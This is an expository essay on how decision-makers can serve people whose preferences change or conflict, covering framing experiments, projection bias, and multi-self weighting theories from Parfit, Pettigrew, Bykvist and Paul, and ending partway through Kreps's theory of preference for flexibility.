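# Changing and Incoherent Preferences: Whose Wishes Should a Decision-Maker Serve?

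## Do people have settled preferences that someone could serve?

In economics and philosophy, a preference is a comparison between options. A commuter prefers the train to the bus if she would rather take the train when she could take either. Economists often record her preferences in a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options she likes better. The numbers can simply encode her ranking and need not measure pleasure or anything else in her head. When outcomes are uncertain, under the standard theory she picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

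A single utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are coherent. Coherent preferences rank all options, contain no cycles (such as preferring train to bus, bus to car, and car to train), and stay the same over time and however the choice is presented.

Welfare economists judge policies and institutions by how well off they leave people, usually from the standpoint of an impartial planner who weighs everyone's interests. Contractarians instead try to justify rules to each person separately, as terms that person could accept from their own point of view.

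Welfare economists have mostly measured how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, a standard called preference satisfaction. Consumer sovereignty is the related principle that people should get what they want and will pay for, whatever their reasons. The two principles differ, since someone may hold that a smoker should be free to buy cigarettes without believing that cigarettes do her any good. Supporters of either principle tend to reject paternalism, the overriding or steering of a person's choice for her own good.

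Serving people's preferences appeals to planners because it requires no theory of the good life, only a record of what people choose, from which a planner can infer what they prefer. This works only if the choices reveal a single ranking, and they may not. A person's preferences can change from one year to the next. They can also conflict at a single moment, if she would answer differently depending on how the question is put. Economists treat the wording of the question, the order of the options and the chooser's mood as context, meaning features of the situation that affect what she chooses but that they assume do not affect how good the options are. Much depends on that assumption, because somebody has to decide which features count as mere context.

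### One choice in two wordings

The best-known example of preferences conflicting at a single moment involves a question about a disease. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

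| Wording | Sure programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both rows describe the same pair of programmes. Because each respondent saw only one version, the experiment did not show that any individual contradicted themselves. But support for the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower under the second wording. If the two groups were alike, at least about half of the respondents would have chosen the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second. Tversky and Kahneman observed the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

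Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further step from it matters less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and $20, for example, feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. When the options are described in lives saved, the reference point is 600 deaths, so saving 200 people for certain looks like most of what anyone could hope for. When they are described in deaths, the reference point is zero deaths, so 400 certain deaths look nearly as bad as 600.

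The two wordings may not be quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and a respondent might hear it as "at least 200". The choice was also hypothetical, made on a brief classroom questionnaire. Neither problem affects a second experiment in the same paper, in which 150 people made two choices side by side. In the first, 84 per cent chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent chose a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Seventy-three per cent made both of these choices, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The pair they turned down gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the two combined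 gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. A version with real payoffs produced much the same pattern.

Here the same person, in one sitting, chooses a combination that apparently nobody wants once they see it whole. This can naturally be called a mistake, because the respondents would presumably agree. The disease problem is harder. A respondent who sees both versions learns that she would have answered inconsistently. Her answers would violate what Kahneman and Tversky (1984) call invariance, the requirement that different descriptions of the same problem should not yield different preferences. But invariance does not determine whether she should prefer the sure programme or the gamble.

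The way a choice is described also affects what people choose when real money is at stake. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, one participant in ten played for real. One group considered a two-stage game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who reached the second stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but they had to choose between these before the game began. Of this group, 74 per cent chose the $30. Another group was given the same overall odds as a single choice between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, and only 42 per cent chose the $30.

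### Seven ways for a taste to change

Preferences that change over time raise a different difficulty, because change has several causes and they do not all have the same standing.

Some preferences change because people learn something. A man orders the house red every Friday until he finds out that it gives him migraines. He stops ordering it, but his underlying preference has not changed, since he never wanted migraines. Philosophers would say that his preference for the red was derived, because it rested on a more basic preference and a false belief.

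Habit can change a person's preferences without any new belief. An office worker who never cared for coffee starts to drink it because there is a machine by her desk, and a year later she cannot begin the day without it. Adaptation is a response to a lasting circumstance rather than to one's own consumption. A family that moves to the far north hates the dark in its first winter and hardly notices it by the fifth. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they have adjusted to what a person has or can get. Preferences that come from a mood pass faster. A hungry shopper who fills her trolley before dinner would have bought half as much after it.

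Preferences also change over time. Some drift, as when somebody adores a band at seventeen and finds it tiresome at forty, but can point to no event in between that made the difference. People also cultivate preferences deliberately. For example, a person who is bored by opera may take a course in it because she wants to become someone who loves it. And some experiences transform a person, changing many of her preferences at once in ways she could not fully imagine beforehand. Having a first child is the usual example, and religious conversion is another.

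Of these changes, only learning plainly corrects a mistake. The wine drinker would have accepted, even when he still ordered red, that proof it caused his migraines was a reason to stop, so he can criticise his old choice by a standard he held at the time. The forty-year-old has no such standard for criticising her younger self, because she was not wrong about the music she used to like. The opera student's case is closer to learning, since she endorsed the change in advance, but her earlier taste for pop songs was still not an error. Transformation is even harder to treat as a correction, because the new parent judges her old life by standards she gained from having a child.

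Other kinds of change can still involve mistakes. A student may take up smoking, falsely believing that she will find it easy to quit. Her later craving doesn't correct a mistake, even though her prediction was wrong. Information can also change a taste without showing that the old one was mistaken. A woman who hears that her brother has died may lose all pleasure in dancing, though the news is no evidence against dancing.

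Some economists have tried to explain apparent changes in taste without assuming that people's basic tastes change. On their account, the heroin user has always wanted euphoria, and past use has made it harder for her to achieve. They explain fashion in a similar way, saying that people have always wanted distinction but what counts as distinguished keeps changing. Models of this kind can fit the behaviour, but this is weak support because models with changing tastes can fit it too. Either way, a decision-maker would still have to ask whether the addict's present demand deserves the same weight as the wishes she had before she started using heroin.

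### Real change and noisy measurement

Appetite for risk is a good test case for how much preferences change, because researchers have asked the same people the same questions at intervals of up to two decades. But a different answer does not necessarily mean a different preference. Someone who chooses a gamble in March and a guaranteed sum in September may have become more cautious, but she may also have been close to indifferent both times, or have misread the question.

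Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled individual data from 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They sorted the measures into three groups. Propensity measures are based on how willing people say they are to take risks, frequency measures on how often they say they do risky things such as drinking or smoking, and behavioural measures on what they do in a task, such as choosing between lotteries. Across these measures, the team calculated 74,264 test-retest correlations, which show how far people keep their places relative to one another from one occasion to the next. They then used a statistical model to separate random error from systematic change. The model's reliability figure is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

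The share of variation between people that was not noise was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures, so about three-quarters of the variation in a typical lottery task is noise. Frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical conduct. After the model removed error, the three groups looked similar, with some change and a good deal of long-term stability. The self-reports were a little less stable than the major personality traits, and the stability of the propensity measures peaked in middle age.

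When a person's answers in a lottery task are inconsistent, the most likely explanation is that the task measures her preferences badly. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer preferences from a few observed decisions, and economists have relied heavily on such tasks, partly because real choices seem more trustworthy than what people say. The errors don't simply average out, either. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences (2022)*, a meta-analysis, starts from the observation that in most risk-taking tasks, researchers often mistake random choices for a taste for risk.

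A high test-retest correlation is also compatible with a whole generation changing its tastes together, because it tracks only people's relative positions. If everybody became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 1.

Bagaïni and colleagues also asked whether different measures agree on who the risk-takers are. The average correlation between measures was only 0.17, and between groups of measures, such as questionnaires and lottery tasks, it was about 0.1 or lower. Noise does not fully explain these results. Reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the correlations, far less than whether two measures belonged to the same group and dealt with the same area of life. One reading is that "risk preference" is a single name for several different things. Pedroni and colleagues (2017), who compared methods, suggest a more unsettling one, that people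 may construct their risk preferences when a researcher elicits them, using thought processes that differ from one method to another. If so, at least some of the time people had no settled preference for a better instrument to measure. The meta-analysis cannot show which reading is correct.

### Predicting what one will want

People could cope with changing tastes if they saw the changes coming. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested whether they do, with 200 employees of firms and institutions in Amsterdam. An experimenter offered each person a free snack to be delivered in one week, with a choice of apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars. Half chose right after lunch and half late in the afternoon. Half of each group knew the snack would arrive after lunch and the other half knew it would arrive late in the afternoon, making four groups of fifty. The table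 shows how many in each group ordered an unhealthy snack.

| | Delivery when hungry | Delivery when sated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered when hungry | 78% | 44% |
| Ordered when sated | 56% | 26% |

(The paper reports inconsistent figures for the two mixed groups, so 44 could be 42 and 56 could be 54.) The difference between the columns shows that people did allow for their future appetite. But the rows also differ, and they shouldn't, because how hungry someone is on the day she orders doesn't affect what she will enjoy a week later.

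Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), built a general account on results like these. People with projection bias understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Write u(c, s) for the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, addiction or simply being used to something. A person now in state s′ predicts her utility in a future state s as

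ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) u(c, s) + α u(c, s′)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts perfectly. At α = 1 she assumes that she will always want what she wants now. The snack data give a feel for the size of the bias, provided one takes the two groups whose state did not change (78 and 26 per cent) as the true tastes of hungry and sated people. Sated people who ordered for a hungry afternoon should then have reached 78 per cent and got to 56, which leaves them about 40 per cent short of the full distance. Hungry people who ordered for a sated afternoon fell about a third short. These are shares of a group and not utilities, so they are no more than a rough guide to α.

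The bias appears well beyond food. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review, people who had been given a coffee mug asked $6.37 on average to part with it, while people without one would pay $1.85. The owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and the buyers guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each group adjusted its guess from its own valuation toward the other group's, but not far enough. People also mispredicted their own prices. In a related study, participants imagined owning a mug and named their price, but when they were then given the mug, they asked for more than they had predicted. In medicine, people who were not patients rated the quality of life on long-term dialysis at 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, while dialysis patients rated their own at 0.56.

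Patients and healthy people might use the scale differently. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that more precise scales made the gap larger, and that prompting people to think about adaptation can narrow it. They acknowledge noise as a possible exception, because people expect to get used to it but find it increasingly irritating. The evidence on hunger is less consistent. In *The Hungry Lens*, March and Gluth used eye-tracking and found that hungry people give more weight to taste and less to health. But *The impact of hunger on indulgent food choices (2024)*, which reports a survey of 461 people, describes the literature as mixed, with some studies finding no effect of hunger on choice.

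A second result from Amsterdam shows people abandoning their plans for reasons other than bad forecasting. When the snacks arrived, the experimenter let everyone choose again. Of the 99 people who had ordered fruit, about 70 now took something unhealthy, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Even among people who were sated on both occasions, the unhealthy share rose from 26 per cent to about 70 per cent. These people could have predicted their later appetite from their current one, and Read and van Leeuwen conclude that they were not mistaken about what they would want. They were willing to plan self-control for the following week but not to exercise it when the snacks arrived. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which a person makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it although nothing unforeseen has happened.

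A person's choice between two snacks can reverse as they get closer in time, even if her valuation of each never changes. In Read and van Leeuwen's illustration, a virtuous option brings 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, a tempting one brings 100 at once and 100 later, and the chooser counts any delayed benefit at half its value. On the day, the virtuous option scores 25 + 100 = 125 and the tempting one 100 + 50 = 150, so she chooses the tempting one. A week ahead, all the benefits are delayed and count half, so the virtuous option scores 112.5 against 100 and she prefers it.

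The evidence for settled preferences is shakier over decades. In *The end of history illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, how much they would change in the next ten, or both. They compared the predictions of people of each age with the recollections of people ten years older. At every age, the older people recalled more change than the younger people predicted. The researchers concluded that people think they have finally become themselves in the present, and reported that participants overpaid for future opportunities to indulge their current tastes.

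The comparison is between different people, and half of it relies on memory. The 38-year-olds might exaggerate how much they have changed, in which case the 28-year-olds' predictions could be accurate. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained soon after publication that data on actual change would make the effect easier to believe. The original study had already compared the reported personality changes with measured changes in a separate sample of 3,808 adults. The amounts were similar, which is some evidence against exaggeration, though it does not show that individuals remember correctly.

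The gap between forecast and recollection can also appear for a statistical reason, without any illusion. Suppose a man scores 50 for extraversion and thinks he is equally likely to be at 40 or 60 in ten years. His best single forecast is 50, so a researcher who uses that forecast will record that he expects no change, although he expects to move ten points. Ten years later he knows which way he went, and he reports the full ten-point change.

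Researchers who followed the same people over time did not clearly find this pattern again. Busseri and Harris (2020) report that most American adults in their sample either forecast their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) defended their original finding. Busseri and Harris trace the disagreement to whether researchers count the direction of change or only its size. Life satisfaction is not a preference, so their result does not refute the claim about tastes. But there is better evidence that people underestimate how much their tastes will change by next week than that they do so for the next ten years.

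Some conflicts between a person's answers are easy to resolve. A decision-maker who suspects noise can ask again, and one who suspects ignorance can supply the missing fact. Neither helps with the office worker who ordered an apple after lunch and a week later, just as well fed, wanted the chocolate. She knew her appetite on both days. Under consumer sovereignty, the decision-maker should give her what she wants, but that principle doesn't settle which of her two choices to follow. Giving her the apple overrides what she wants now, and giving her the chocolate puts no weight on her considered order. The disease problem raises the same difficulty, except that the passage of time can't explain the conflicting answers. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find it unclear what aligning an AI system with a person even means when her preferences change or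 conflict across contexts.

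## When a person's earlier and later wishes conflict, which should count?

The office worker who ordered an apple and then wanted chocolate had only a snack at stake, but choosing a career can change what a person wants for decades. Pettigrew (2018), in a draft of the 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and police work leaves very little, so with her present values she would find police work frustrating. But people tend to take on values that suit their work. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and so would not find the job frustrating.

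Philosophers call a person as she is at a particular time a "self". This is shorthand for her outlook at that time, and it does not imply that several people share her body. Pettigrew assigns these utilities to Aneri's selves:

| | Police job | Conservation job |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, as a police officer | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, as a conservation officer | 3 | 5 |

We can assume for now that all the numbers are on one scale, so that the later police officer really does value her job more than Aneri now values conservation. Whichever job Aneri took, she would then prefer it to the other. As a police officer she would prefer police work by 10 to 1, and as a conservation officer she would prefer conservation by 5 to 3. She would be glad of either choice, so asking whether she will be glad can't help her decide.

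Five rules for weighing her wishes give different results. For the rule about duration, suppose she has held her present values for ten years and will work for another thirty.

| Rule | How it applies to Aneri | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Follow present wishes | 5 beats 3 | Conservation |
| Follow the wishes held when the outcome arrives | The police officer gives her own job 10, the conservation officer gives hers 5 | Police |
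| Follow the wishes held for longest | In the police, thirty years of new values outlast ten of old ones; in conservation, the old values last forty years | Whichever job she takes |
| Act only where all the selves agree | Aneri now and the later police officer disagree | None |
| Add up the selves with weights | With half the weight on the present self and half on the later one, 6.5 beats 5 | Police |

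### Wishes from the past

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), recalls that as a young man he wanted most of all to be a poet. He has since lost that desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that a person wants something only if they will still want it when they get it. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 into his pension and get a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today, but if he wants the rides only because he enjoys them, and he expects to hate them at ninety, he has no reason to pay. Parfit says that his desire to be a poet was not conditional in this way.

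Most people would probably say that the older Parfit can forget about poetry. Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for anyone to decide partly on the basis of what they wanted ten years ago. Yet a theorist who counts all of a person's wishes has to count the abandoned ones, because what she wanted at twenty was as much her own wish as what she wants at forty. If the theorist counts only her current wishes, the standard of welfare shifts every time she changes her mind. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt argued that changing desires undermine preference satisfaction as a standard of welfare, and he preferred to judge lives by happiness.

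Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, agrees that preference changes can cause problems for the preference-satisfaction view of welfare, but thinks fewer of them do. For example, a woman who cares only about pleasure plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday she prefers steak. Her limited preferences, which compare situations with her tastes held fixed, have changed. Her extended preferences, which compare combinations of a situation and the tastes she would have in it, are the same, because she always wanted whichever dinner would please her most. The steak is therefore better for her by both her earlier and later standards. Voorhoeve finds a real conflict only where extended preferences change.

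Some cases seem to show that past wishes matter. Brandt credits one to Parfit and James Griffin, and Pettigrew adds detail to it. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has prided himself on facing death without religious comfort, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If only his present and future wishes count, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Pettigrew replies that Bill's values have not changed and that he is tempted to act against them, as someone who values her health may still reach for the chocolates. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, an atheist who converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. When she asks for a priest, few people would object on behalf of her earlier self.

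So the deathbed case doesn't show that abandoned values count, but Pettigrew thinks another kind of case does. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her, and hoped she would go to university. The grandmother has died, and Roshni is leaning slightly against going. It seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's hopes change her decision. Pettigrew argues that a person may likewise give some weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her. I think it's fair to object that the analogy is weaker than he needs, because gratitude to oneself isn't a familiar duty in the way that gratitude to a grandmother is. But he only aims to show that giving weight to the past is sometimes permissible, and Brandt's claim that it never is looks too strong.

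Counting wishes by how long a person holds them gives past wishes much more weight than this. Voorhoeve imagines a man who has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. If the longer-held preferences count for more, evening classes in art appreciation would improve the banker's life even though he sees no value in them. The rule has another defect in Aneri's case, because she can make either set of values the longest-held just by taking the job that goes with it.

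### Present wishes or later ones

A person has to decide with the values she has now, and it is not obvious why she should work toward goals she has not yet adopted. Following her present wishes need not make her short-sighted, because she may already want her later self to be content. The difficulty arises when she disapproves of what she will come to want.

In a well-known example from Parfit, a young Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as the husband she made the promise to. Many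 people feel that she would wrong the young man if she gave in to the older one.

But the nobleman's wish is about the peasants, who need the land whatever he comes to think. His case may show that ideals can still count after a person abandons them, without showing anything about what is good for him. Voorhoeve's main example avoids this objection because it involves only what a man wants for himself. A struggling artist rates his possible futures from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). He gives 0.8 to remaining a struggling artist who loves art, and 0.3 to becoming a successful banker with a banker's tastes. If he did become that banker, he would rate the banker's life 1. If each outcome is judged by the wishes he would have in it, business school raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. By that standard, resources that would help him remain an artist are less valuable to him than resources that would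 make him an easily satisfied banker.

Voorhoeve objects that people care about which preferences they have. Someone who didn't mind whether he went on loving his partner, or caring about world poverty, could hardly be committed to either. Yet following the wishes the man has as an artist also has an unattractive result. Suppose he becomes a banker, is happy, and then gets the chance to turn back into an artist. By his original values, he would gain by accepting, even though he no longer holds those values and nobody coerced or deceived him into giving them up.

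Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives priority to the wishes of the person who actually leads the life. In his view, how someone would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. In one of his examples, a philosopher can take a post in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and would come to prefer whichever life she chose. In another, an unmarried person would come to regret either marrying or staying single. Asking which life the later self will prefer gives no stable answer in either case, but asking how the person would feel about each life while leading it can give one, if her feelings in the two lives are comparable. For Aneri, this second question favours the police, because she would rate that life 10 while leading it and the other only 5.

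Another of Pettigrew's cases gives a reason to doubt that later approval settles what to do. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she conceived now, she would love that child and would not wish she had had a different one. Still, it seems plain that she should wait. Bykvist could answer that his claim is about what makes a life good for the person living it, while Deborah's decision also concerns her child. That seems right, and it limits what his view can show. A planner may be able to use his view to judge how well off Aneri would be in the police, but it doesn't follow that Aneri must become someone she would now dislike for the sake of being better off.

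### Acting only where every self agrees

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The multi-self Pareto rule applies this idea to one person's selves. Under this rule, a decision-maker chooses one option over another only if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the alternative. The rule appeals to anyone who dislikes paternalism, since following it never means overriding one self for the sake of another. It also doesn't require weighting the selves or measuring how strongly each one feels.

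The drawback is that it often gives no answer, as in Aneri's case. She still has to do something, so the outcome will depend on what happens by default. If the council's offer stands while the police place lapses, she will end up in conservation, though no one has shown that it is better.

Bykvist has found a problem that arises even when all of a person's selves agree. In the table below, a positive number means the person favours a life, zero means she is neutral about it, and a negative number means she dislikes it.

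| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes if she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Whichever life she leads, she prefers life 1, so life 1 is better for her by a principle that Bykvist calls Dominance. But she would be neutral about life 1 while leading it, and glad of life 2 while leading that. If a life is good for someone if and only if she favours it while leading it, then life 2 is good for her and life 1 is not, so life 1 cannot be better. The two principles therefore contradict each other. Showing this requires only distinguishing between favouring a life and not favouring it, without comparing how strongly she would feel in each life.

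One response is that a person's earlier and later selves would not disagree in this way if both were fully informed. Bykvist grants that information would help when someone wants a thing only if she will go on wanting it. A person who wants to be married on that condition will lose interest once she learns that her desire won't last. But information would not help when the attitude expresses an ideal, such as a religious conviction that marriage is sacred.

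Bykvist's solution is to give up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her. A defender of unanimity could reply that the woman in life 2 is pleased with everything, including the life she isn't leading, and that it is odd to count a life as better because the person in it has become easier to please. Most people would hesitate to take a pill that made them delighted with any life. Bykvist has shown that we must give up one of two appealing principles, but it is less clear that we should give up Dominance.

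### Adding up the selves

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a most prudent life as one in which a person always acts so as best to coordinate and satisfy his past, present and future desires. Pettigrew turns a similar thought into a formula. He proposes that a person should treat her selves as a group and combine their utilities, much as a committee might combine its members' judgements. The value of an act a is

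V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here s is a possible course of events, and Pₐ(s) is how likely she now thinks s is if she does a. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is the utility her self at time i would give to doing a in s, and αₛ,ᵢ is that self's weight. For each s, the weights add to 1. So she takes a weighted average of what her selves want, but uses only her present beliefs about what will happen.

Suppose that Aneri is certain how each job would turn out, and that she gives no weight to her past selves, a weight of α to her present self, and 1 − α to her later self. The police job is worth 3α + 10(1 − α). The conservation job is worth 5α + 5(1 − α), which is always 5. She should join the police if α is below 5/7, or about 0.71, and take the conservation job if α is above that. Setting α to 1 means following only her present wishes, and setting it to 0 means following only the wishes she will have when the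 outcome arrives.

The choice then depends almost entirely on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't claim to derive them from rationality. He finds few constraints on them, and those are closer to morality. Instead, he offers considerations for the person to reflect on. Following Parfit, he suggests giving more weight to selves with whom one is more closely connected, whether because they made sacrifices for one's benefit, share one's memories and beliefs, or share one's values. Considering shared values moves Aneri back toward conservation, since the police officer she might become matters less to her the more their values differ.

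A critic can fairly complain that a person torn between two careers will be just as torn about whether the weight α should be 0.6 or 0.8. Pettigrew answers that decision theorists too often take people's values as given, and that helping someone think through her weights is useful even if it does not dictate the result. This defence is reasonable when Aneri is choosing for herself, but less comforting when a planner chooses for her, because whoever sets the weights decides which of her wishes prevail.

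Pettigrew also acknowledges that the sum can depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. His remedy is to describe them in enough detail to include everything any of the selves cares about. That would be hard for Aneri, who doesn't yet know everything a police officer cares about.

### Putting two selves on one scale

So far the police officer's 10 has been on the same scale as Aneri's present 5, but the usual way of measuring utility does not guarantee a shared scale. An economist picks any two numbers for the best and worst outcomes, then works out the utility of everything in between from the gambles a person would accept. If she is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, the utility of that outcome is 80 per cent of the way from the worst outcome's number to the best's. Because those two numbers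 are arbitrary, the economist can multiply all the person's utilities by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without misrepresenting her preferences.

Rescaling utilities is harmless for a single self, but it can reverse the result when the utilities of several selves are added together. Suppose we divide the police officer's utilities by five, so that her ratings become 2 and 0.2 instead of 10 and 1. Her preferences stay the same, including those between gambles. But the police job is now worth 3α + 2(1 − α), which is never more than 3, so conservation wins whatever the weights. Adding a constant can also change the result. In a fixed group of people, adding ten to one member's utilities raises every option equally, so the ranking stays the same. But the police officer will exist only if Aneri joins the police, so adding ten to her utilities raises the total for that job alone.

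Economists face the same problem when they compare different people. *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (Harsanyi, 1953) addressed changing tastes more than half a century before Pettigrew. Harsanyi later proposed that a sympathetic observer could compare people by ranking outcomes paired with the person who experiences them, as well as outcomes alone. She might judge that being Ben with a broken leg is worse than being Camille without a job. If she can also judge gambles over such pairs, the ordinary method will put Ben and Camille on one scale. Aneri could try the same with her own selves, by asking whether being herself now in one situation is better or worse than being her later self in another.

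The choices that most require comparing a person's earlier and later wishes are those that would change her most. Those are also the choices for which she can least reliably imagine her later self, though imagining being herself at fifty may seem easier than imagining being someone else.

A mechanical alternative is to give every self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. If Aneri's only outcomes are the two jobs, the police job gets 0 from her present self and 1 from the police officer, for a total of 1 − α. Conservation gets 1 from both her present self and the conservation officer, for a total of 1. So conservation wins whenever her present self has any weight, and the method ignores the possibility that police work would suit her far better. Pettigrew adds that, on this method, a man could increase the utility of a lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible tortures, since each new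 worst outcome pushes everything else up the scale.

Pettigrew prefers to match intervals, which requires a person only to compare differences in desire, not to sense how intense a desire is in absolute terms. A police officer who remembers her old outlook might judge that, with everything else in her life the same, her liking for police work has grown by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two suitable judgements like this would fix both the unit and the zero of the new scale. However, Aneri needs the answer before she takes the job, when she has no memory of being an officer. She could ask serving officers who once thought as she does, but that would again rely on comparisons between different people.

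A government that wants to treat people fairly has to compare how well off they are, and it wants a standard that each of them can accept. Given these difficulties, Voorhoeve suggests using a list of goods that people with very different values recognise, such as health, leisure, wealth, job satisfaction, time with family and friends, and the means to develop the tastes and aims one wants to have. The usual objection is that such a list ignores how much each person cares about each item. Voorhoeve replies that preference satisfaction can't fully respect each person's view of her own good either, once her extended preferences change. His list would help an official compare Aneri with her neighbour. It would do less for Aneri herself, because somebody would still have to decide how much self-direction counts against job satisfaction, which her selves disagree about.

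### Values that nobody can know beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul questions whether Aneri could fill in the table at all. Paul argues that experiences that transform a person's preferences, such as having a first child, can also teach her something she could not have learned any other way. A person normally judges a possible future by imagining herself in it. She can't accurately imagine an experience of this kind before having it, so she has no utility to assign to it and can't work out which option has the highest expected utility.

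Pettigrew replies by treating the unknown utility as another uncertainty. Suppose Aneri learns that half of the recruits who started out like her came to love police work, as her table assumes, while the other half kept their old values. Her later self's expected utility for the police job is then halfway between 10 and 3, or 6.5. The job is worth 3α + 6.5(1 − α), which beats conservation's 5 only if α is below 3/7. If her present and later selves get equal weight, she should now choose conservation instead of the police.

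Paul objects that someone who makes such a choice from statistics about other people is not choosing authentically, because she doesn't know what it would be like to live with what she is choosing. This seems too demanding. People take advice about marriage and emigration from those who have tried them, and their decisions don't seem any less their own. Paul's worry about the evidence is stronger, since the average recruit may be a poor guide to how Aneri would change.

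Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become in it. Aneri can answer that without predicting how much she would enjoy police work. But wanting to find out is something she wishes now, so Paul's approach still follows her present wishes, and the wishes she would have as a police officer don't count.

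## How should someone choose when they do not know what they will want?

Aneri may not have to choose her career today. Suppose she could spend a year on a general public-service course that leads to either job, then choose. The course would prepare her less well for each job than specialised training would, so she needs to know how much the delay is worth. Economists model this as two choices. Today she chooses a menu, which is a set of options, and later she picks one option from it.

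The economist Tjalling Koopmans made an early attempt to describe such choices in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962, published in a book in 1964). At a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a decision-maker who gives up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors in the future". His example was a planner who builds equipment that can make many kinds of goods, although other equipment would be more economical if the planner knew which goods to make. Koopmans admitted that his 1962 speculations had not gone very far, and he thought the idea would be difficult to formalise.

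### Ranking menus

Kreps (1979) developed the formal theory in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. Suppose a diner must decide now which dishes will be available to her at a dinner several months away. Here x ≽ y means she likes menu x at least as much as menu y, x ∼ y means she is indifferent between them, and x ∪ y is the menu containing every dish on either. Kreps placed three conditions, or axioms, on how she ranks menus drawn from a finite set of dishes. The table labels them only for convenience.

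| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Order | She can compare any two menus, and her ranking is consistent | x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
| Flexibility | Adding items never makes a menu worse | If x contains y, then x ≽ y |
| Redundancy | Items that add nothing to a menu still add nothing when the menu grows | If x ∼ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ∼ x ∪ y ∪ z for every z |

The redundancy axiom is the least obvious. If the diner sees no point in adding cod to a menu that already has salmon, she presumably expects to like salmon at least as much as cod whatever her mood. She should then also see no point in adding cod to a menu of salmon and steak.

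Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a finite list S of possible future tastes, and a utility U(b, s) for each dish b under each taste s, such that the diner ranks menus by

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s), where s runs over the tastes in S and the maximum is over the dishes b on menu x

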